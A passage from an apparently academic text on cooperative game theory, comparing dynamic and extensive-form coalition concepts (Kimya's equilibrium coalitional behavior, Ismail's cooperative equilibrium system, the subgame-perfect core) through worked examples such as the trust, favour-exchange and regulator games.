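So far only the final state has mattered. Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray proposed a different approach in 2003, in which players receive a payoff in every period and negotiations may never end. A process of coalition formation gives the probability of each possible move from the current state. Let Vᵢ(x) be player i's expected total payoff from state x onwards, where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each following period:

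Vᵢ(x) = E[uᵢ(x₀) + δuᵢ(x₁) + δ²uᵢ(x₂) + …], with x₀ = x.

The process is an equilibrium process of coalition formation if every move is profitable and efficient for the coalition that makes it. A move from x to y is profitable if Vᵢ(y) ≥ Vᵢ(x) for every member i of the coalition, and efficient if no other move available to the coalition would give every member a higher value. If some coalition has a move that all its members strictly prefer to staying, play must leave the current state.

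The efficiency condition applies maximality to total payoffs over time. In the false-hope game, player 2 would move from b to d, so player 1 stays at a. In the false-fear game, player 2 would move to c, but player 1 must first spend one period at b with a payoff of 0. Moving is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) to player 1 and staying is worth 1/(1 − δ), so player 1 moves only if δ is at least 1/10. The static theories do not account for the payoff lost on the way to a better state.

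Vartiainen reports that Konishi and Ray proved such a process always exists in their model, but it may randomise or cycle. The roommate example has no equilibrium process that settles on a pair without randomising, unless the players have memory. An endless cycle is a reasonable prediction for people who can change rooms every month. It is less useful for negotiators who have to sign one agreement, because it doesn't identify one they could sign.

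Ray and Vohra later added a protocol, a rule that determines which coalition may act in each period. A simple game shows why. Player 1 can leave a state worth (1,1,1), after which players 2 and 3 can move together either to (10,5,5) or to a state where either of them can end the game alone. If player 2 ends it, the payoffs are (0,20,10), and if player 3 does, they are (0,10,20). Players 2 and 3 both prefer either ending to the 5 they would get at (10,5,5). But under Xue's theory, no path from the state where they would compete to act first is stable, so player 1 may leave in the hope of getting 10.

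If a fair coin decides which of the two may act, each expects 15 from the final state. If they are patient enough, they will therefore choose this option over (10,5,5), so player 1 does better to stay. The coin removes the gap in Xue's theory, but it is an extra assumption about the negotiations. If the protocol never let player 2 or 3 act alone, they would choose (10,5,5) and player 1 would be right to leave.

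## Complete plans of coalitional moves on a game tree

In an ordinary sequential game, a strategy specifies what one player does at every decision point. Kimya extends this idea to groups in *Equilibrium coalitional behavior*. A single plan specifies which coalition moves at each point and the move it makes. The plan is an equilibrium if no coalition gains by changing it. The theory needs no protocol to decide who acts, and it applies directly to game trees, so we can compare it with subgame-perfect equilibrium.

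### Nodes, moves and plans

An extended coalitional game has players and nodes, and each node z has a list of actions. An action (z, z′, S) means that coalition S can move play from z to z′. Staying at z may also be an action, and if it is the only one, z is a terminal node. Different coalitions may have actions at the same node. An ordinary game tree is the special case in which all the actions at each node belong to a single player.

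Players have preferences over whole paths rather than states, so the same definitions cover two kinds of theory. In the static version, players value a path by its last node and rank any path that never ends below every path that does. In the dynamic version, players collect a payoff at every node they visit and discount later payoffs by a factor δ.

A coalitional behavior φ is a complete plan. It selects one action at every node, including nodes that play will never reach under the plan. Let σ(z) be the path that play follows from z under φ, and σ′(z) the path under another plan φ′. A coalition S can deviate from φ to φ′ if two conditions hold at every node where the plans differ:

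- If φ prescribes a move by a coalition T, at least one member of T is in S and can refuse to take part.
- If φ′ prescribes a move by a coalition T, every member of T is in S.

The deviation is profitable if, at every node z where the plans differ, every member of S strictly prefers σ′(z) to σ(z). An equilibrium coalitional behavior (ECB) is a plan from which no coalition has a profitable deviation.

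A deviation may change actions at several nodes, some much later than others. The members must all gain from it when they look ahead from the start, and they must all still prefer to go through with each later change when play reaches it, even those who don't move there.

### A partner who leaves for someone else

Kimya's first example has three players and six nodes. Play starts at node a and cannot stop at a or c. The payoffs below fit the example.

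| Node | Possible moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 to d; players 1 and 2 to c; players 2 and 3 to b | |
| c | Player 2 to e; players 2 and 3 to f | |
| b | None | 0, 3, 2 |
| d | None | 1, 1, 1 |
| e | None | 2, 2, 0 |
| f | None | 0, 1, 3 |

Suppose the plan is for player 1 to move from a to d, and for players 2 and 3 to move from c to f if play reaches c. This plan gives everyone a payoff of 1. Players 1 and 2 can deviate by moving together from a to c, after which player 2 moves to e instead of f. At a, this raises both their payoffs from 1 to 2. At c, it raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 2 and player 2's from 1 to 2. The deviation is profitable, so the original plan is not an ECB.

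The new plan does not last either. Instead of going to c, player 2 can move to b with player 3, which raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 and player 3's from 0 to 2. Player 1 then gets 0, less than under the original plan.

Nobody can improve on this third plan. Player 2 already gets their highest payoff in the game, and player 3 could do better only at f, which play cannot reach without player 2. This plan is the only ECB. Any plan to go from c to f fails because player 2 prefers e, and once players expect e to follow c, a plan to start with d or c fails as just described.

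Player 1 should hesitate to make the first deviation, since player 2 will abandon it for a better partner. But ECB counts every profitable deviation, regardless of what might follow. The nestedness restriction in coalition-proof Nash equilibrium would not help player 1, because player 2 undoes the deviation with an outsider. If players 1 and 2 were the only ones who could revise their joint plan, neither would want to change it.

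### Credible deviations

Under Kimya's second concept, credible equilibrium coalitional behavior (CECB), a profitable deviation counts only if no deviator would regret it because of later deviations. The definition starts with basic games. The subgame at a node contains every node that play can reach from there, and a game is basic if its only subgame with more than one node is the whole game. Examples are a tree with a single move and a cycle that play cannot leave.

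In a basic game, a set Y of plans is credible if it contains exactly those plans from which every profitable deviation has a deterrent in Y. Suppose coalition S deviates from φ to φ′. A plan φ\* in Y is a deterrent if

- a chain of profitable deviations leads from φ′ to φ\*, and every coalition on the chain prefers φ\* to the plan it abandons;
- at least one member of S does not prefer φ\* to φ.

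A player prefers one plan to another if they prefer the path it gives at every node where the two differ.

This is Chwe's definition of a consistent set, with plans as the states and profitable deviations as the moves. His argument therefore shows that there is a largest credible set and that it is never empty in a finite game. One difference is that every step of the chain must be profitable immediately as well as in the end, as in Harsanyi's first definition of farsighted dominance.

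In a longer game, Kimya tests each change in a reduced game. The reduced game at a node keeps that node's choices but replaces each later subgame with the payoffs the new plan would give in it. Nodes on the same cycle stay together, because play can reach each of them from any other and they share one subgame. A profitable deviation is credible if it passes the test in the reduced game at every node where it changes an action. A CECB is a plan from which no coalition has a profitable and credible deviation.

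In the example, player 2 will choose e over f at c. The reduced game at a can therefore end at b with payoffs (0,3,2), at c with (2,2,0), or at d with (1,1,1). Moving to b is credible because no coalition has a profitable deviation from it. Moving to c is not credible because players 2 and 3 can safely switch to b. Moving to d is also credible because, although players 1 and 2 could switch to c, players 2 and 3 might then switch to b and leave player 1 with 0.

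The game therefore has two CECBs. In one, players 2 and 3 move to b at the start, and in the other, player 1 moves to d. In both, player 2 plans to go from c to e. The original plan is still not a CECB, because it has players 2 and 3 going from c to f, but one of the two CECBs leads to the same outcome.

That outcome also depends on an assumption about who acts first. Players 2 and 3 both get more at b than at d, and they can move to b at the start. But if the plan is for player 1 to move to d, they cannot deviate, because player 1 can make that move without their consent. The plan determines who acts at a, and nothing in the description of the game justifies that choice. As with Dutta and Vohra's rational expectations, the players need to share an expectation that the theory does not explain.

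### Changing one action at a time

A coalition can change any number of actions at once, so checking every possible deviation would be hard in a large game. Kimya proves a one-step deviation property for both concepts, which means that in a finite game without cycles we only need to check deviations that change the action at one node.

Suppose coalition S has a profitable deviation from φ to φ′. Because the game is finite and play never returns to a node, the two plans differ at some node z but agree at every node that play can reach from there. S can change the action at z and leave the rest of φ as it is, because the conditions on refusing and making moves apply to each node separately. Play then follows σ′(z) from z onwards, which every member of S prefers to σ(z), so this smaller deviation is also profitable. If the original deviation was credible, so is the smaller one, because φ′ and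 the new plan agree after z and give the same reduced game there.

We can therefore find all the equilibria by backward induction. In the example, we choose e at c before deciding what happens at a. If a node has several equilibrium actions, we follow each separately.

### Why groups add nothing when players move alone

On a finite game tree with perfect information, a complete plan of moves is an ordinary strategy profile. If a coalition has a profitable deviation from this profile, then by the one-step property it also has one that changes the action at just one node. The player who moves at that node must belong to the coalition and gain from the change, so that player could make it alone. Allowing coalitions to deviate therefore rules out no additional profiles, and the ECBs are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

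The CECBs are the same profiles. A player's switch to their best action at a node is credible because nobody else can undo it in the reduced game, and the player has no reason to.

In the trust game, the backward induction plan is for player 1 to choose Not and for player 2 to choose Keep after Trust. At the start, both players would gain by switching together to Trust and Return, which would raise their payoffs from (1,1) to (2,2). But the switch also changes player 2's action after Trust, where Return gives player 2 only 2 instead of 3, so the deviation is not profitable. The plan with Not and Return also fails, because player 2 would gain by switching to Keep after Trust, even though play never reaches that node. The plan with Not and Keep is the only ECB and the only CECB.

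Kimya's equivalence also covers games with ties, where ECB differs from perfectly coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (PCPNE). Suppose Keep gives player 2 a payoff of 2, the same as Return. PCPNE then excludes the plan (Not, Keep), but ECB allows both it and (Trust, Return), because moving from the first plan to the second changes player 2's action after Trust without a strict gain for player 2 at that point. PCPNE seems the better guide here, because both players are better off under (Trust, Return).

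### Favours, once and forever

The equivalence no longer holds when the game has no last move. Kimya shows this with a game in which player 1 decides whether to do player 2 a favour, and player 2 sees the decision before choosing whether to do one for player 1. A favour raises the receiver's payoff by 1 and lowers the giver's by 1/2. If both do favours, each gets 1/2. If only one does, that player gets −1/2 and the other gets 1.

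When the players play once, player 2 refuses no matter what player 1 does, so player 1 refuses too and both get 0. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and hence the only ECB and CECB.

The same game shows why CECB uses reduced games. The largest credible set of the whole game also contains a plan in which player 1 does a favour and player 2 returns it. Player 2 would gain 1/2 by not returning it, but might fear that player 1 would then withdraw the first favour. The same reasoning made (2,2) stable in the trust game when the players could keep revising their strategies. On a game tree that fear makes no sense, since player 1 has already moved. The set even contains a plan in which player 1 does a favour, gets nothing back and ends with −1/2. In the reduced game at player 2's node, player 1's move is fixed.

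Now suppose the players repeat the game forever and discount payoffs by δ each round. Refusing every favour is still subgame-perfect, because a player who does a favour lowers their own payoff and gets nothing in return. But the two players can switch together to a plan in which each does a favour as long as nobody has ever refused one.

The switch must pay at every node where an action changes. At the start of a round, each player expects 1/2 in every round instead of 0, so both gain for any δ above 0. The harder case is player 2's decision after receiving a favour. Refusing, as in the original plan, gives player 2 a payoff of 1 now and nothing later. Returning the favour gives 1/2 in this round and in every later one. Player 2 gains if

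(1/2) / (1 − δ) > 1,

which holds when δ is greater than 1/2. Player 1 gains here too, since player 1 has already paid for a favour and would otherwise get nothing for it. So when δ is above 1/2, the joint switch is profitable and refusing forever is not an ECB.

It is not a CECB either. In the reduced game at each changed node, a single player chooses between continuing the exchange and ending it for good, and prefers to continue.

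No finite version of this deviation would work. If the players agreed to exchange favours for a hundred rounds, player 2 would have no reason to return the last favour. The one-step property therefore fails in infinite games, although it holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium when players discount the future. A single player who gains from an infinite deviation also gains from a long enough finite part of it, because distant payoffs hardly matter. But a coalition's members must want to keep their promises at every changed node, including the last.

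Every ECB of an infinite game tree is still subgame-perfect. Suppose a single player can gain at some node by changing several of their actions. If the player gains at every changed node that play then reaches, the change is a profitable deviation. Otherwise, take the first of these nodes where they do not gain and restore the original plan from there on. The player then does at least as well as under the full set of changes, and so gains at all the earlier changed nodes. Either way, the original plan is not an ECB.

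Under the plan that replaces perpetual refusal, both players are supposed to refuse forever after either refuses a favour. But the same joint switch would then be profitable and credible again, so the plan is neither an ECB nor a CECB. Under CECB's definition, the deviation to this plan still counts as credible because later punishments are fixed in each reduced game, even if the players would cancel them together. This is a weakness, because the deviation relies on a threat that neither player would want to carry out.

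The kind of one-round punishment that made cooperation renegotiation-proof solves the problem here too. A player who refuses must do a favour in the next round without receiving one, after which both players resume the exchange. If player 1 is the one who refuses, player 2 also withholds the favour in that round. The victim gets 1 instead of 1/2 during the punishment, and so has no wish to cancel it. The offender can accept it, for −1/2 now and 1/2 in the next round, or put it off by a round, for 0 now and −1/2 in the next. The payoffs after that are the same. Accepting is better if

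−1/2 + δ/2 > −δ/2,

which again requires δ to be above 1/2. The same condition stops either player from refusing in the first place. The pair cannot gain by deviating from the exchange itself, because no other pattern of favours gives them a higher total payoff. With this punishment, exchanging favours is an ECB. For patient players, then, the concept excludes perpetual refusal and unforgiving cooperation, both of which are subgame-perfect.

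### Taking turns

Checking one change at a time can also miss a profitable deviation when play can cycle. Kimya gives an example with four states, in which the players can stay in the current state instead of moving. The example works with the following payoffs per period.

| State | Payoffs | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | None |
| b | 0, 4 | Player 1 to a or c |
| c | 4, 0 | Player 2 to b or d |
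| d | 0, 1 | None |

Suppose the plan is for player 1 to move from b to a and for player 2 to move from c to d. Starting at b, player 1 gets 0 today and 1 in every later period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). If player 1 instead moves to c, player 2 will move to d, so player 1 gets 4 once, worth 4δ, and nothing after that. Moving to c is therefore no better if δ is at least 3/4. Player 2 faces the same choice at c. Under this condition, no single change is profitable, so the plan is an equilibrium process of coalition formation, the concept Konishi and Ray proposed.

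But player 1 could always move from b to c, and player 2 could always move back. Starting at b, player 1 would get 4 in every second period, worth 4δ/(1 − δ²), which is more than twice the value of the original plan. Player 2 would also gain, getting 4/(1 − δ²) instead of 4. At c, the positions are reversed and both gain again. The joint deviation is therefore profitable at both nodes, so the original plan is not an ECB. Each player gives up a safe payoff of 1 per period because the other will move back, and neither can arrange this alone.

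Kimya proves that every ECB in the dynamic version is an equilibrium process if no player is indifferent between any two states. The example shows that the converse is false. It also shows that a cycle can result from an agreement to take turns rather than from a failure to agree.

### When every plan has a profitable deviation

Some games have no ECB, even if they last for only one move. Suppose Ann, Bella and Carol have the same payoffs as before and must choose once which two of them will share a room. Any pair can make the choice. If the plan is for Ann and Bella to share, Bella can move in with Carol, her favourite, instead. Bella then gets 3 instead of 2, and Carol gets 2 instead of 1. A pair can gain in the same way by deviating from either of the other two plans, so none of the three is an ECB.

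All three are CECBs because Carol might then leave Bella for Ann, which is also why all three pairs belong to the largest consistent set (LCS). Every finite game has a CECB. Each reduced game has a nonempty largest credible set, so there is always something to choose during backward induction, and a similar procedure works for games with cycles. But guaranteeing existence makes the CECB less precise, as it does the LCS.

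The static version of ECB has the same existence problem as Dutta and Vohra's strong rational expectations farsighted stable set (SREFS) because the two concepts support the same final states under two conditions. No player can be indifferent between two states, and every coalition must be able to make any move that a smaller group within it can make. The SREFS rules out only single changes of plan, whereas ECB rules out changes at any number of nodes. This difference doesn't matter in the static version because an endless path is worse than any ending. Any profitable deviation must therefore reach an end, and the last change on that path is profitable by itself.

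In negotiations over how to divide what coalitions can earn, Kimya finds that if a static ECB leads to the same outcome from every starting point, that outcome is in the core. Conversely, for any core outcome, some ECB leads to it from every starting point. In any other state that has a coalition of two or more players, unless part of the core outcome is already in place, at least one member of such a coalition gets no more than at the core outcome and is willing to leave. Once the players are on their own, they can form the coalitions of the core outcome one by one. If the core is empty, no ECB can have a single outcome, although one with several may exist.

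### Does the plan need a procedure?

Kimya describes a bargaining game that could produce a plan of coalitional moves, since the plan itself does not specify how a coalition agrees to move. At each node, a player proposes an action, and everyone who would take part accepts or rejects it in turn. If all accept, play moves on. If someone rejects it, that player makes the next proposal. Negotiating forever is the worst outcome for every player.

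In finite games where neither play nor profitable deviations can cycle, the outcome of any ECB is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome of this bargaining for some order of proposers, with strategies that do not depend on earlier proposals. This supports the claim that ECB makes sensible predictions. But the order of proposers matters, so the theory has not shown that the procedure is irrelevant, and choosing among plans takes the place of choosing who proposes first.

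### Plans that remember who deviated

In an infinite tree, a plan can depend on how play reached the current position, so it can punish particular deviators. Kimya uses this in a model where people form and cut links. Three players get 3 each if all of them are linked. If only two are linked, those two get 4 each and the third gets nothing. In all other networks, everyone gets nothing.

The full network is the outcome of an ECB if the players are patient enough, for much the same reason that (3,3,3) was stable in Dutta and Vartiainen's example. If players 1 and 2 cut out player 3, players 2 and 3 then link with each other and leave player 1 out forever. Player 1 gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, which is worse than 3 in every period if δ is above 1/4. Player 2 loses nothing by punishing player 1, since a link with player 3 is also worth 4. However, player 2 gains nothing by switching partners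 either, so the punishment depends on player 2 following the plan despite being indifferent.

The punishment also needs someone outside the deviating pair who can take part in it. Suppose a single link has value only if it joins players 1 and 2, while the full network still gives everyone 3. Player 3 then has nothing to offer either of them after being left out. In the only ECB and the only CECB, players 1 and 2 link at the start and keep only that link, although the full network would produce a total of 9 instead of 8.

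## Groups that can bind themselves during play

On a finite game tree, Kimya's coalitional plans lead to the same outcomes as subgame-perfect equilibrium because each player can reconsider when their turn comes. The result changes if a coalition that forms during play acts as one player from then on. Its members choose a joint course of action and carry out all of it, including moves they would later prefer to change.

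In the regulator game, the buyer and the seller can form such a coalition after a ban. Ismail assumes a coalition values each outcome by the payoff of its worst-off member. Not buying is worth 1 to the pair because the seller gets 1, and buying at the high price is also worth 1 because the buyer gets 1. Buying at the low price is worth 2, so the pair chooses it, with payoffs (1,3,2). Both members prefer this to Ban-Not. The regulator foresees that a ban would leave it with 1, so it allows the product and gets 2. After Allow, the buyer and the seller trade at the low price even if they act separately, so the outcome is (2,4,3) instead of Ban-Not.

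The regulator cannot avoid this by forming a coalition of its own. The buyer already gets 4, its highest payoff in the game. The seller would do better only at Ban-Buy-High, where the regulator would get 1.

### Coalitions as players in the tree

*The strategy of conflict and cooperation* (Ismail 2018) makes forming a binding coalition part of the game. The latest revision (2023) defines a cooperative extensive-form game as an ordinary game tree with a payoff function for every coalition that can form. A coalition's payoff can depend on how the other players have grouped themselves, and its members' payoffs include any cost of forming it. The coalition chooses its moves based on its own payoff, but each player decides whether to join by comparing their individual payoffs. If no coalition of two or more players can form, the solution is subgame-perfect equilibrium.

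Ismail's solution, the cooperative equilibrium system (CES), specifies which coalitions form as well as what they do. It relies on parallel games. These are copies of a subgame in which the player who moves first has joined one or more later movers to become a single player. With perfect information, we work backward through the tree and do the following at each decision point:

1. Find the best action the mover can take alone, given what the others will do later and which coalitions they will form. The result is the first benchmark.
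2. Solve the parallel game for each coalition the mover could form with later movers, and list the results from worst to best for the mover.
3. Go through the list in order. If every member of the mover's coalition strictly prefers a result to the current benchmark, that result becomes the new benchmark.
4. Take the last benchmark as the solution at this decision point.

A joint deviation is credible under CES if it survives this procedure. The test is recursive because the solution of each parallel game must also survive the procedure. It ends because each parallel game has fewer players than the original. Unlike coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (CPNE), CES allows a member of one coalition to leave and join an outsider.

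Ismail illustrates this regrouping with four firms. Firm 1 enters either a small market or a large one. In the small market, Firm 2 fights or accommodates the entrant, and if it fights, Firm 3 then makes the same choice. In the large market, only Firm 4 responds. Each coalition maximises its members' total payoff. One version of the game has these payoffs:

| Course of play | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 |
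|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 accommodates | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Small, 2 fights, 3 fights | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Small, 2 fights, 3 accommodates | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Large, 4 fights | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Large, 4 accommodates | 60 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

If all four act separately, Firm 1 enters the small market and Firm 2 accommodates. But once Firm 1 has entered, Firms 2 and 3 can agree to fight, which gives them 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 30. Firm 1 would then get 0, so if it acts alone, it enters the large market instead and gets 20.

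Firms 1 and 2 can both do better by agreeing on entry into the small market and accommodation, which gives them 30 and 40 instead of 20 and 0. Firm 2 then gives up its deal with Firm 3. But if Firm 1 enters the large market and Firm 4 accommodates, those two firms get 60 and 70 instead of 30 and 0, and this is the final outcome.

Firm 4 would get 100 if Firm 1 acted alone, but it accepts 70 because Firm 1's alternative is now the deal with Firm 2, which leaves Firm 4 with nothing. This comparison depends on the order of the list, which always runs from the mover's worst result to its best. Ismail allows for other starting points and orders of offers, but the basic procedure includes no reason why the talks should follow this order.

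Money can change the result again. Suppose Firm 2 starts with 100 units and the others have none. If Firm 2 pays 31 units to Firm 1 for entering the small market, Firm 1 ends with 61 instead of 60, and Firm 2 ends with 109 instead of 100. Ismail uses this case to show how one player might buy another's cooperation, as in corruption.

### Existence without efficiency

Ismail proves that every finite cooperative extensive-form game with perfect information has a CES in which nobody randomises. Finite games with imperfect information also have a CES, although the players may need to randomise. A CPNE, by contrast, does not always exist. Finding a CES by hand soon becomes impractical, however, because the number of subgames and parallel games to solve grows exponentially with the number of players.

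Even players who can bind themselves may fail to reach an efficient outcome. In another of Ismail's examples, one of three identical firms chooses its output first, and the other two then choose theirs at the same time. With his illustrative numbers, a merger of all three would earn 250. Instead, the two followers merge, the leader stays out and earns 125, and each follower earns 31.25. If merged firms share the gains from merging equally, as Ismail assumes, the leader would get only about 120 by joining.

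The choice of payoff function can also determine whether a coalition forms. Suppose the buyer and the seller in the regulator game maximised their total payoff, as the four firms do. After a ban, the high and low prices would both give them a total of 5. If the seller's payoff from the high price were slightly above 4, the coalition would choose that price, so the buyer would refuse to join. The ban would then work, even though both would still prefer trading at the low price to not trading. Ismail suggests that the players could instead choose between specific contracts, which would let them agree on the low price.

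### The subgame-perfect core

Chander and Wooders also treat a coalition as a single player, but they assume that payoffs are in money, which its members can divide in any way. When a coalition S forms at a decision point x, the other players who still have moves to make act individually. Let w(S; x) be the highest total payoff that S can get in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the resulting game.

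A list of payoffs p, one for each player, belongs to the subgame-perfect core if it divides the total payoff at some ending and

w(S; x) ≤ Σ pᵢ, summed over the members i of S,

for every decision point x on the way to an ending with that total, and for every coalition S whose members all still have moves to make from x onwards. Because this includes the coalition of all players at the start, p must divide the largest total in the game. The ordinary core of the game imposes the inequality only at the start. The subgame-perfect core also imposes it later, much as subgame-perfect equilibrium applies Nash's condition in every subgame.

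In the trust game, Trust-Return gives the largest total payoff, 4. At the start, each player can get 1 without the other's cooperation, so the ordinary core contains every division of 4 that gives both at least 1. But after Trust, player 2 can get 3 by choosing Keep. The subgame-perfect core therefore contains only (1,3), where player 1 pays player 2 one unit for choosing Return and player 2 receives all the gain from trust.

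Chander and Wooders apply the same reasoning to a long centipede game. Two players start with $1 each. Each time a player continues instead of stopping, that player loses $1 and the other gains $2. If neither stops, the game ends at ($100, $100). Backward induction gives ($1, $1). The ordinary core contains every division of $200 that gives each player at least $1. The subgame-perfect core contains only ($99, $101), because player 1 could get $99 and player 2 could get $101 by stopping at their own last decision.

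The players can reach this outcome by changing the payoffs at only one ending. If player 1 has to pay player 2 $1 at the end, continuing throughout is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the modified game. Chander and Wooders prove that every payoff list in the subgame-perfect core can be reached this way. The centipede agreement is fragile, however, because both players are indifferent between stopping and continuing at their last decisions. If player 2 stopped there, player 1 would get $98, so even a small doubt about player 2 would give player 1 a reason to stop first and take $99. The players can't divide the final $200 to break one tie without making the other player prefer to stop.

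Chander and Wooders also define a subgame-perfect strong Nash equilibrium as a strategy profile that remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium whichever coalition acts as a single player. Every such equilibrium is also coalition-proof in their version of the subgame test. The centipede game has none, since its only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the pair $2 when they could get $200. Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, has one. In its only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players agree at once and divide the whole dollar, so they could not gain more by acting together.

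If we read the payoffs in the regulator game as money, the game's subgame-perfect core is empty. The largest total payoff is 9, at Allow-Buy-Low. The regulator can claim 3 by banning the product, because the definition assumes that the buyer and the seller would then act separately. But the buyer and the seller can claim 7 as a pair, because a regulator who faced them as one player would allow the product. These claims add up to 10, which is more than the 9 available. When the core is empty, Chander and Wooders predict a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which here is Ban-Not.

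They also mention a variant, based on an idea of Eric Maskin's, in which the players outside a deviating coalition form their own coalition. The regulator can then claim only 2. Once it has allowed the product, the buyer can claim 4 and the seller 3, so the only division left is (2,4,3), the same outcome as in Ismail's theory. In this game, then, the regulator bans the product if outsiders remain separate but allows it if they form a coalition.

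### What makes the agreement binding?

Chander and Wooders interpret the subgame-perfect core as a contract that assigns payoffs to every ending. Any coalition can cancel the contract during play, so it is credible only if no coalition would gain by cancelling it. In the trust game, player 2 doesn't have to be forced to choose Return, but someone has to make player 1 pay the agreed unit afterwards. Chander and Wooders suppose that a court can verify which ending the players reached, but not their actions. The distinction between endings and actions is hard to maintain in a game tree with perfect information, because each ending reveals every move that led to it.

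An earlier version of Chander and Wooders's paper, from 2011, also considers players who cannot bind themselves. They define a self-enforcing core in which coalitions may use only coalition-proof plans. In the trust game, this core contains only (1,1), so it does not overlap with the binding solution, (1,3). They find the same conflict in an example with this structure and conclude that the right concept depends on whether the players can write binding agreements. *Implementation of subgame-perfect cooperative agreement in an extensive-form game* (Kuzyutin, Skorodumova and Smirnova, 2021) covers games that also give payoffs before the end and lets the players redistribute money at each step. This could reduce how much depends on a final payment.

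Ismail treats an agreement as binding if the coalition's members would do worse by breaking it than by keeping it, even though they remain free to break it. In the regulator game, suppose the seller incurs a penalty k for charging the high price after promising the low one. The seller gets 4 − k from breaking the promise and 2 from keeping it, so the promise is binding only if k is greater than 2. With a smaller penalty, the outcome is Ban-Not again.

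A court is unlikely to impose such a penalty, because the promise concerns an illegal sale. Repeated dealings might enforce the promise instead. Suppose the ban stays in force and the same buyer returns every period, but leaves for good if the seller raises the price. By breaking the promise, the seller gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later period, so it keeps the price low if the weight δ it puts on the next period is at least 2/3.

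The order of moves can also make a contract unnecessary. If the seller had to set a price before the buyer decided, and could not change it after the sale, it would choose the low price even under a ban, because the buyer would not buy at the high price. The regulator would then allow the product even if the buyer and the seller acted separately.

Ismail uses everyday examples to argue that separate action also needs an enforcer. He notes that people form cartels and trade drugs and organs despite laws against it, and that they routinely make agreements, some as simple as an email. Outside a laboratory, preventing such coordination is costly or impossible. He therefore lets players form coalitions by default and excludes a coalition only if something prevents it from forming.

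These examples are a good reason not to assume that people will act separately, but they do not show that every promise between them will hold. Under perfectly coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (PCPNE), the ban works even though the buyer and the seller can talk freely. Ismail's framework can represent this too by leaving the pair off the list of coalitions that can form, which makes the solution Ban-Not. The regulator therefore cannot use the procedure to find out whether the pair can bind themselves, because the answer is one of its inputs.

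The regulator may have to act without knowing whether the buyer and the seller can make a binding agreement. Let q be the probability that they can, and suppose the regulator cares about its average payoff. A ban gives it 1 if they can and 3 if they cannot, for an average of 3 − 2q, while allowing the product gives it 2 either way. It should therefore ban the product if q is below 1/2 and allow it if q is above 1/2.

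## The same sequential games under each concept

PCPNE and Kimya's coalitional plans apply directly to a game tree, but Chwe's largest consistent set (LCS) and the farsighted stable set (FSS) are defined on abstract games. Applying them to the trust game therefore requires translating its tree into states and moves. There are two natural ways to do this, and they give different answers.

### Decision points as states

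The more literal translation turns every decision point and every ending of the tree into a state. Players can move only forward along the branches. A tree has payoffs only at its endings, but play in an abstract game can stop at any state, so the decision points need payoffs too. The usual assumption is that each player gets the same payoff at every decision point, and that this payoff is lower than the player would get at any ending.

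On every finite tree, the LCS and the only FSS then both consist of exactly the endings. Nobody can move away from an ending, so nothing dominates it and it belongs to both sets. Every ending that play can still reach from a decision point indirectly dominates that point, because everyone who moves along the way prefers the ending to the unfinished game. The FSS therefore excludes all decision points.

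The LCS excludes them too. Chwe's procedure first removes the decision points where a player can end the game at once, because that player is sure to gain by doing so. Play can no longer stop at those points, so a player who moves to one of them is also sure to reach an ending and gain. The next round removes the points one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

This works backward through the tree, as backward induction does, but it doesn't use the players' preferences among the endings, so rearranging the payoffs would not change the result. In the trust game, both sets contain Not, Return and Keep. In the regulator game, both contain all six courses of play. Because the sets only describe where play can stop, they don't help a regulator decide whether to issue a ban.

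Even this result depends on how the game is translated. Suppose Not is what happens if player 1 does nothing, rather than an action. The start is then a state worth (1,1), where play may stop, and we can let the unfinished game after Trust be worth (0,0). The resulting game has the same preference orders as Ray and Vohra's false-hope game, so the FSS now contains only Return and Keep, while the LCS still contains all three outcomes.

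Whether player 1 refuses or merely does nothing should make no difference, and backward induction gives (1,1) in both cases. Kimya calls the option to stand still at every state a minor difference between abstract games and games for coalitional plans. Coalitional plans lead to (1,1) either way, so the difference is minor for them, but it is not minor for the FSS.

### Plans that stay open to revision

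In the second translation, the states are strategy profiles, and the players can revise their plans publicly before anyone carries them out. The LCS of the trust game then contains only Trust-Return, because player 1 can still respond to a plan to Keep by withdrawing trust. On the tree, player 1 has already moved when player 2 chooses Keep.

Open plans also change the answer in the regulator game. A profile now specifies the regulator's ruling, the buyer's response to each ruling and the seller's price after each ruling, which makes 32 profiles. Chwe's procedure leaves only the four that lead to Allow-Buy-Low.

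To see why, consider the profile in which the regulator allows the product, the buyer buys after either ruling, and the seller always charges the low price. No profile indirectly dominates this one. The buyer gets the highest possible payoff. The regulator would prefer Ban-Not, but if it switched to Ban, neither the buyer nor the seller would want to give up their trade for that outcome. The seller would do better only at Ban-Buy-High, and the regulator would never issue a ban to reach that outcome.

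A coalition that gains by moving straight to this profile risks no later loss. This rules out every profile that leads to Ban-Buy-Low, Allow-Not or Allow-Buy-High. Ban-Buy-High fails because it gives the regulator and the buyer only 1 each, and together they can switch to Allow and be sure of at least 2 each, since the regulator would not return to a ban for a payoff of 1.

This leaves Ban-Not and Allow-Buy-Low. From Ban-Not, the buyer and the seller can announce that they will trade at the low price under the ban. The regulator would then get 1, so it would rather allow the product. The seller might be tempted to announce the high price first, but play cannot stop there, because the regulator and the buyer would respond. The buyer and the seller can therefore be sure of ending at Allow-Buy-Low, which both prefer to Ban-Not, so the procedure removes Ban-Not too. The ban works when the players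 move in the order set by the tree, but fails when they can all keep revising their plans.

### Which situations fit which translation?

The tree fits situations where an action is final and others can still choose how to respond, such as paying in advance, shipping goods on credit or handing over a secret. Announced plans fit negotiations over a treaty or a coalition government's programme, where everyone can see the current draft and nobody acts on it until the parties stop changing it.

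The result depends on whether player 1's action is irreversible and whether a contract binds player 2 to a promise. The outcome Not arises in the trust game only if player 1 cannot withdraw and player 2 can still switch to Keep. If both are bound, they choose Trust-Return. If neither is bound, Chwe's concept also gives Trust-Return. So the players can do better with no commitment than when only player 1 is committed.

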